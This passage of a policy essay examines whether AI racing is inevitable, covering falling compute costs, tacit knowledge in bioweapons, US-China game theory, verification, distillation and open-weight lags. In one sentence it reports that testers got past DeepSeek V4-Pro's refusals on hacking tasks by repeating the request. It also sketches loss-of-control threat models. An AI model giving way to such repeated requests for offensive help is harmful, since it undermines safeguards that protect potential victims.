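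How much this lead matters depends on the task. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leader can barely improve and everyone else can catch up. In financial trading, a slightly better model may take most of the profit. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to encounter dangerous capabilities first, which gives society some time to prepare. A company could use its stronger model to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt this would work as well in biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence. If a $1 million model can help someone make a pathogen, a far better model is useful only if it helps to stop them.

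The period for preparation also depends on each actor having to train its own model. If a developer publishes its model's weights, others can use that model without paying to train their own.

### How fast AI becomes cheaper

Most estimates of algorithmic progress measure the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given result. Cheaper chips reduce the cost further, by a factor of about 1.3 a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) and about 1.5 according to *From AGI to ASI*. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, this lowers costs by a factor of about 4 to 4.5 a year, so the $100 million run would cost $1 million after a little over three years instead of 4.2.

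In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated from 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that algorithmic progress halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a similar rate of 3.2-fold a year, based on the price of running open-weight models after removing the effect of better hardware.

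Several other recent estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later paper by Ho and others, gives a main estimate of sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds 16- to 60-fold for models released between 2023 and 2025. In his Epoch newsletter, Ho writes that published estimates, including their margins of error, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His own guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

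| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Source of the estimate | Time for a $100 million run to reach $1 million, at constant chip prices |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 2.0 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI, expectation for the following year | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, upper result for 2023–2025 | 1.1 years |

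The estimates differ so much partly because there is little data. Developers often do not disclose how much computing power they used, and models soon score too highly on a test for it to track progress over many years. One method is to find models that match an older one with less computing power and fit a trend line through them, which can give absurd results when there are few points. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computing power in training. If that rate continued every month for a year, it would be a 244-million-fold improvement. The other method is to fit a statistical model, and its result depends on assumptions such as all companies having equally good techniques at any given time. Ho accepts that this assumption is false and that correcting it could change his results a great deal.

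Some of the measured progress also comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it copied and needed only 3% of the computing power. Most calculations leave out the cost of training the larger model. A developer that relies on distillation has to wait for a leader to build the model it copies, so slowing the leaders would slow that developer too.

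*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that everyone benefits equally. It attributes most of the gains from better algorithms to the switch from an older design to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help large training runs far more than small ones. For very small runs, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips, while the extrapolated gain for the largest runs exceeds 20,000-fold. The experiments were tiny, and Ho points out that the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude.

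If the finding holds, part of the measured progress came from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) infers that, with such algorithms, capabilities would eventually stagnate if developers stopped increasing their computing power. The rates in the table may therefore not continue if the largest training runs stop growing.

Even by the slower estimates, in which training needs about a third as many chips each year, a model that took 10,000 advanced chips to train in 2022 took only about 1,000 in 2024. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments relying on limits to computing power would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and that the approach would probably fail if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

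### DNA and practical skill

Prices have also fallen steeply in biology. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, reading a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. Much of the fall came in the few years after 2007, when laboratories adopted machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. The price of writing DNA has fallen more slowly. Companies charged several dollars per letter for synthetic genes in the early 2000s and less than ten cents by the late 2010s, so the price of a 1,500-letter gene fell from thousands of dollars to about $150.

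The laboratory skill that cheap DNA cannot replace is largely tacit knowledge. People learn it by doing and from one another, and written instructions do not fully convey it. The sociologist Harry Collins found in the 1970s that no laboratory he studied had managed to build a new type of laser from published descriptions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

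In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies this idea to weapons programmes, drawing on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She argues that the necessary skill belongs to teams in particular places and is hard to move. The Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, received written procedures and experienced staff from older sites but still needed years to produce an anthrax weapon. Secrecy makes the work harder, because a hidden programme restricts who may talk to whom and cannot recruit openly. A ban may therefore slow a technology even if some people break the ban, since they have to work in secret.

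The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese sect with some scientifically trained members. It tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, but its attacks with them are not known to have killed anyone. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, using a strain intended for animal vaccines. The sect also made the nerve agent sarin, which it used to kill at least 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

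Aum's failure can't be attributed to a lack of tacit knowledge alone, because the sect also had the wrong strain and was badly run. A more competent group might have got further, and the American and Soviet governments did eventually build biological weapons. The need for tacit knowledge is better seen as a cause of delay, which can shrink as kits, contract laboratories and automated equipment let people buy steps they once had to learn.

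### Can a chatbot replace a teacher?

A language model might also shorten the delay by explaining procedures and diagnosing mistakes. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks with a harmless virus. Together, the tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, but all of them had the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

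The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group, and people with AI tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial benefit.

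The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because far fewer people succeeded than its designers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills better from a demonstration than from text. Yet more than half of those without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. The need for tacit knowledge was a weaker barrier than they had supposed, at least for that technique.

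The novices also had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which someone working alone would have to obtain, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. These conditions made the trial easier than a real attempt. But the models dated from mid-2025, and the participants had only four hours' training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models and better tools may help novices more.

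## State rivalry as a reason no one can stop

According to the argument from rivalry, the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI would gain a decisive lead over the others. A state's rivals will not stop, and if they promised to, nobody could verify that they had. So, on this view, every state must race, even one that fears the result. Most writers who make this argument apply it to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and to the United States and China. Few expect a single advance in biotechnology to settle the balance of power in the same way.

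### Whether a lead would be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would bring a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that for him to be right, military capability would have to jump suddenly. If it grew gradually, other states could keep up by building their own systems, or could see the danger and attack the project before it succeeded. The ASI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still destroy its opponent's cities has a way to resist.

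Both conditions are hard to meet. An ASI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses these worries but also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even an ASI would struggle to overcome countermeasures. And if AI strengthens a state mostly by spreading through its economy, being the first to develop it matters less than using it well. Still, a government could race for an advantage that nobody can obtain, as the United States built missiles to close a missile gap that did not exist.

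### A worked example

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, can help test whether rivalry leads states to race. Suppose two states each decide whether to race or pause. If both pause, each scores 0. If one takes the lead, it gains 10 points and the other loses 10. If both race, each has an even chance of leading, so the average score from the lead is 0. A disaster, such as losing control of the AI, takes 100 points from each state, whoever caused it. The table gives one state's expected score at two levels of risk.

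| This state | Its rival | Risk of disaster 5% with one racer, 7% with two | Risk of disaster 15% with one racer, 20% with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Pauses | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| Pauses | Races | −10 − 5 = −15 | −10 − 15 = −25 |
| Races | Races | 0 − 7 = −7 | 0 − 20 = −20 |

At the lower risk, a state does better by racing whether its rival pauses (5 against 0) or races (−7 against −15). Both states therefore race and score −7, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both paused, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

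At the higher risk, a state does better by matching its rival, which makes this a trust dilemma. If the rival races, racing scores −20 and pausing −25; if the rival pauses, pausing scores 0 and racing −5. A state should therefore pause if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to pause. If *q* is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing scores −25(1 − *q*) on average and racing scores −5*q* − 20(1 − *q*), and the two are equal at *q* = 0.5.

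If the rival pauses, racing is worthwhile only if the risk of disaster with one racer is below 10%, because above that the expected loss exceeds the prize. If the rival races, it has already created part of the risk, so joining the race is worthwhile unless doing so adds more than 10 percentage points. If one racer made disaster 15% likely and two made it 30% likely, pausing would be best whatever the rival did. Two governments that value a lead equally could therefore still disagree about racing, because one thinks the technology more dangerous.

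### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a trust dilemma because the main reason for racing, that ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, also makes racing dangerous. Rival states would have a reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories before it succeeds. An AI that could overpower every army would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and the sudden jump in capability needed for a decisive advantage would leave them little time to develop methods of control. Even if they kept control, the few people in command of the system could overpower their own country's institutions, so the United States might lose its democracy by winning the race.

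To illustrate the dilemma, Katzke and Futerman give each state a payoff of 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps the last two figures, which would make cooperation the best choice whatever the other side did.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will, compared with 50% in the example above. Both sets of numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the more both sides prefer a joint pause, the less trust they need.

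The weak point is the claim that each state would rather pause if the other did. Katzke and Futerman think a non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political collapse is enough to make this true, but in the example, a 5% chance of a disaster ten times as large as the prize was not enough. Their claim is easier to accept if, as they also assume, states care above all about survival, a view political scientists call defensive realism. Such a state wants a lead only for protection, so it has little reason to race a rival that has paused.

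Some supporters of racing want a lead for reasons beyond protection. Anthropic, for example, argues that democracies must lead in AI because authoritarian governments would otherwise shape the rules for AI and use the best models for automated repression. The more a government values such aims, the more risk it will accept to achieve them.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States believes that it has a 90% chance of controlling an ASI it builds, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States does not. It considers a Chinese ASI, controlled or not, as disastrous as losing control of its own. It therefore builds the ASI, because a 10% risk of disaster is smaller than a 20% risk. But an agreement that cut the Chinese risk to 5% would reverse the decision.

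*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from *The Manhattan Trap*. It models a race in which a catastrophe hurts all players alike. Because the catastrophe's cost is the same in every player's payoff, it cancels out, and racing remains rational even when everyone's existence is threatened. This reasoning works when each side is choosing between going first and letting its rival go first, with the same danger either way. The cost does not cancel when the alternative is a joint pause, in which nobody goes ahead. Using the result to show that a pause is impossible therefore assumes that somebody will go ahead.

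### Four regions

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a disaster would have to be before two self-interested states chose to pause. Their preprint, from KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions, has not been peer reviewed. One state, the front-runner, may be ahead of the other, the laggard. If both make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build artificial superintelligence (ASI).

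A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so the winner takes everything when *W* = 1. If the ASI is uncontrolled, both states lose *C*. A winner that paused is certain to keep control (*s* = 1), while a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing it (*s* = 0.85). Racing also makes a state faster, which multiplies its odds of winning against a pausing rival by e^*B*, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ.

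Let *L* be a state's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice. Two thresholds then determine what it does:

- It pauses in response to a pause if *C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*L*/(1 − *s*) − 1.
- It pauses even against a racing rival if *C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1)*L*/(1 − *s*) − 1.

Comparing *C* with both states' thresholds gives four regions. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, one of the settings that Roussel and colleagues plot, the formulas place the boundaries at these values of *C*:

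| Region | What the states do | Evenly matched states | Front-runner with an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Subversion | Only the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

These thresholds are low, because evenly matched states could agree to pause if losing control were only 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and most people would rate human extinction far worse than that. More uncertainty about ASI lowers the thresholds further. At σ = 0.2, evenly matched states enter the Trust region at about 0.8 and Safe Harmony at about 2.2. A pause is also easier when the winner's advantage is smaller.

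The result depends heavily on a link between risk and speed. Because *B* contains the term 1 − *s*, a state that takes less risk also gains less speed. If racing carried only a 1% risk but increased speed by the same amount, the threshold for the Trust region would rise from 1.6 to about 38. The 15% figure comes from surveys of AI researchers about the dangers of advanced AI in general, so it does not measure how much risk a pause would remove.

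The model also assumes that a pause makes ASI perfectly safe and that one state still goes on to build it and win. A moratorium would be worth less if it left the technical problems unsolved. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including that the states in the model decide only once and cannot choose to continue more carefully. They expect a pause to be harder with more competitors.

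Governments act on what they believe, and Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising. Their evidence includes the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but policy has been less steady than they suggest, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter and has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

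### Whether states can verify a pause

A state can show that it has stopped building a weapon by letting its rival inspect. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections must reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the states will arm even though an agreement would leave both better off.

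They support the theory with three cases, which together account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on German arms without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections. The same trade-off affected nearly every Cold War negotiation over arms.

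In their model, one state can arm and the other can respond with its own weapons, sanctions or war. An agreement without inspections can last only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

Here *S* is the value the agreement saves the two states compared with its collapse. *G* is how much better off a successful cheater would be than under that collapse, and *k* is the cost of arming. In each period, an attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ, and if it fails, the rival detects it with probability τ. The factor δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward for compliance multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

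In the worked example, at the lower risk of disaster, a state scores 0 if it keeps to a joint pause and 5 if it breaks the pause undetected. If its rival notices in time to race as well, the cheating state scores −7. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection exceeds 5/12, or about 42%, so verification does not have to be perfect.

Timely detection is the hard part, however. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state can arm only a little in any one period, so its rival has time to react. If a state could jump suddenly to a decisive lead, its rival would not have that time, so inspectors would have to notice the preparations, such as a large training run. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* adds that verification slows a race during development but makes the final "breakout" stage unstable.

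The prospects for arms control also depend on the type of technology. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines how easily a rival can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Drawing on that work, Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about ASI, because they expect its development to look different from most civilian AI and because an unbuilt system is not yet part of any economy. They suggest keeping the computers that would train ASI separate from those that run military AI, so that inspectors see fewer secrets.

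An ASI project would probably not be so easy to distinguish from commercial AI development. Companies now train general-purpose models for ordinary customers with much the same chips and methods that they would use to build superintelligence. Inspectors might not recognise an ASI project by its size until it had grown well beyond what commerce required.

### How far behind China is

The size of the American lead over China determines how much the United States could slow down without losing it. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that such estimates usually measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. Estimating how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level requires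 a forecast of the follower's chips, talent and methods.

The contest looks closer on other measures. War on the Rocks, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that the gap on Arena, a leaderboard where users choose between pairs of answers, fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. Users may rate two models almost equally even when the models perform very differently on long programming tasks. Kyle Chan testified to a congressional committee that the lag was several months or more and that America had a clear lead in mathematics, reasoning, code and long tasks.

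Part of China's progress comes from distilling American models. CNAS (2026) notes that developers often distil their own models legitimately, but American companies accuse Chinese competitors of distilling theirs without permission. Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with its models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

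The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to estimate how much distillation helps. According to a December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, IFP reasons that leading American companies, with about 16 times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones, should have a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation lets Chinese companies make up about 6.5 months of this, leaving a gap close to the one Epoch measured. The agreement gives the estimate some support, but evidence on how much a model gains from distillation is scarce, and IFP relied partly on DeepSeek's own experiments with its R1 model.

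AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* starts from a smaller American advantage, five times China's computing power, and predicts that China will be 3 to 6 months behind. Some of the difference may be because it compares whole countries, whose chips serve many companies and purposes, while IFP compares the leading developers.

### What an American slowdown would cost

ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow AI development and probably keep its lead, even without an agreement with China. Its main reason is that Chinese companies save effort by following American ones, which it calls "drafting", as when one cyclist rides behind another. They can distill American models, use techniques that American companies have already proved, and buy training data and practice environments for AI a few months later at a much lower price. On this view, if American companies slowed down, Chinese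 companies would have less to follow and would slow down too, contrary to the usual assumption that they would continue at full speed.

One way to slow down would be to limit computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead, but by less than it might seem, because each improvement in capability requires multiplying computing power. IFP's figures allow a rough estimate. A 16-to-1 advantage in computing power is four doublings. If each doubling adds equally to the lead, American companies that lost half their computing power would lose a little over three months. A limit on yearly growth could shrink the lead much more over time, because the ratio would keep falling for as long as Chinese computing power grew faster.

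Companies could also keep building new models but delay their release for safety testing. Suppose distillation and similar methods save Chinese developers six months, and American companies delay each release by six months. Chinese developers would then get new models to learn from about six months later, and the gap between the best models in each country may hardly change. But as ChinaTalk acknowledges, capabilities would keep growing at the same rate inside the American companies. Because this option slows American development least, it best protects the lead but would do little about a danger that arises before release.

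The argument would weaken if Chinese companies stopped depending on American models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways a developer with little computing power can keep up: finding better algorithms and data itself, replicating others' innovations, and learning from rivals' models. Only the first gives it a chance of overtaking the leader. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies will discover more than American ones, which can run more experiments, and points out that American companies also benefit from Chinese discoveries. Still, one important discovery during a long slowdown could put a Chinese company ahead.

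American companies are also making distillation harder. They now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data available to distillers by 90–99%. If such measures last, the American lead should grow towards IFP's 13 months, which would leave more time for a slowdown. But delaying releases would then do less to slow China. ChinaTalk expects the protection to be incomplete, partly because customers who use a model for programming must be able to see its code and actions.

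Finally, these estimates extrapolate from a period when people did most AI research. If AI takes over that research, a small lead may grow rapidly, and losing three months at the wrong moment might matter far more than it would have in 2025. Anyone who believes this has more reason to fear both falling behind and losing control of AI.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Trump treats AI as a race that the United States must win. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that he also opposed global regulation of AI at the November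 summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen.

At the same summit, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He did not promise to slow development, and a state that is behind loses little by calling for coordination. Meanwhile, China's ministries opposed new American limits on remote access to advanced chips.

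Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. That fits the industrial focus of its AI+ plan, although Chan points out that the country's military and security agencies also want the technology. Chinese companies may have other aims. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, an example Roussel and colleagues take from critics of a moratorium. The second step of the rivalry argument, that rivals will not stop, is therefore plausible for AI development in general in China but less certain for a state project to build superintelligence.

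In September the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ in one respect: the White House uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries also expected to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release.

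After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC they had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports his words alongside the account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which mentions human control of AI only in general terms.

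The White House had promised the next exchange by November, but neither government appears to have announced a formal session by early December. So far the dialogue has produced statements of intent that neither limit AI development nor provide for inspections. An incident channel could still be useful, because two governments that learn quickly about an accident are less likely to mistake it for an attack, even if both continue to race.

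### Regulation and reassurance

Much of the rivalry argument's effect is on ordinary regulation, which is far less restrictive than a pause. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that countries must give up safety rules to win the race. He argues that this idea assumes that speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that the lead makes a country safer.

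Abiri argues against racing on the grounds that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that quickly, a country that races gives up lasting protection for a short advantage. Epoch's estimate of a lead of about seven months is harder to dismiss, since supporters of racing may think seven months would be enough at a critical moment. They would still have to explain why the lead would become decisive before the follower caught up.

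Abiri answers the second assumption by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and can encourage innovation. Much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. These findings suggest that testing and reporting rules need not be ruinous, but they are little help in estimating the cost of limiting computing power. He answers the third assumption by arguing that deregulation also helps a country's enemies. Powerful models without safeguards could spread tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons to many groups, and a race would encourage states to deploy systems they cannot control.

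Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, address the fear that drives a weaker state to race or attack. They use "restraint" more narrowly than is usual in this debate. The United States would show that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if it had AI that allowed it to. It could send a costly signal, such as a public promise that would damage its reputation if broken. It could also offer what they call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten their survival.

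In the worked example, reassurance might help at the higher risk of disaster. Suppose a credible guarantee reduces the loss to the state that falls behind from 10 to 2. A state then needs only about a 17% chance that its rival will pause, instead of 50%, for pausing to be its better choice. At the lower risk, the same guarantee does not stop the race, because each state still gains 5 by racing against a rival that pauses, even if it no longer fears losing.

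Credibility is the main difficulty. A government may break a promise once it has become far more powerful, because the gain could exceed any damage to its reputation. A later government may also have different intentions. Patell and Guest accept that it would be hard to reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage alone. But they think partial reassurance could be enough, because a rival is likely to doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will obtain it, or that it would last.

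## Open research as a reason knowledge cannot be held back

The argument from open research begins with an observation by Robert Merton, the sociologist who studied simultaneous discovery, that scientists give credit to whoever publishes a result first. A researcher who keeps a finding secret may lose the credit to a rival. Once a finding is in print, nobody can make its readers forget it. On this view, every competent laboratory soon knows what one laboratory has learned, and a single laboratory's decision to hold back makes little difference.

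This reasoning assumes that researchers want to publish and that readers can use what they read. But a company may earn more by keeping a method secret, and a paper may be of little use to someone without chips, money or laboratory skill.

### Ideas, code, data and weights

An AI research paper describes an idea, but a reader who wants the same result must still write the program, collect data and pay for training. If researchers also publish their code and data, the reader only has to pay for training. Open weights let the reader use the trained model without doing any of the three.

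Nobody can reliably withdraw a dataset or a model's weights once others have copied them. In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million photographs of faces, but researchers went on using copies. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and Meta sent takedown requests but could not retrieve the copies.

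A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can withdraw the model, watch for misuse, ban users and repair weak safeguards. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute, open release permanently ends these options, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards and pass on copies. DeepSeek's open V4-Pro model occasionally refused the institute's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

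### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, so knowledge does not spread immediately. Epoch AI compares the two groups on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score and counted back to the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This lag averaged four months. Epoch had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

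Epoch's standard for catching up is lenient. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch resampled the test results and recalculated the scores many times. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the samples. The lag would have been six months if Epoch had counted only open models that actually scored higher. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The real gap may be larger, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their strongest models.

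AISI measured the gap in hacking ability with 70 short tasks and with simulated computer networks, where a model must carry out a long attack alone. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on the short tasks and matched Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the networks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a slightly longer lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

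| Estimate | Ability tested | Period or models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

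AISI's lower figure for 2026 may not reflect a lasting trend. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". The Decoder reported that the two bodies later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the American leaders at offensive tasks.

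These lags measure the time until somebody releases comparable weights, which is only indirect evidence of how fast knowledge spreads. The developer of an open model may have read others' papers, distilled a closed model or made the same discoveries independently.

Reasoning models are a better test of secrecy. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering. The company kept the training method secret and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Four months later DeepSeek published the weights of a capable reasoning model, R1, and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on a set of machine-learning tasks and finds that R1 did not fully catch up. By comparison, open developers had needed more than a year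 to match GPT-4. OpenAI's secrecy thus seems to have gained it months, and competitors could see from the release itself that the approach worked.

### Laboratories that stopped publishing

OpenAI made an early attempt to hold back a model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, which could write fluent paragraphs. It feared that people would use the full version to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published a small version first and then larger ones in stages, ending with the full model in November. By then two computer scientists from Brown University had built and published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity.

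The GPT-2 case supports the argument from open research, but conditions favoured imitators. OpenAI had described its method in detail, and the training run was cheap even then. In 2024 the researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced the model for $672. Developers of frontier models now disclose much less about their methods and spend far more on training.

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. The company cited both competition and safety. Google, whose researchers had published the transformer in 2017, also became more guarded. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

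Competition explains much of this secrecy, so here the profit motive reduces openness. A company has more reason to keep a discovery secret when it is worth more. This is a problem for the inevitability claim, which assumes that profit and open research both help knowledge spread. However, some secrets still get out when researchers change employers and take their ideas with them.

In 2026 American companies also began restricting who could use their strongest models for hacking. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive work. If the latest lag between closed and downloadable models applies to Mythos Preview, defenders have roughly half a year before attackers can download a comparable model.

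### Who still publishes weights

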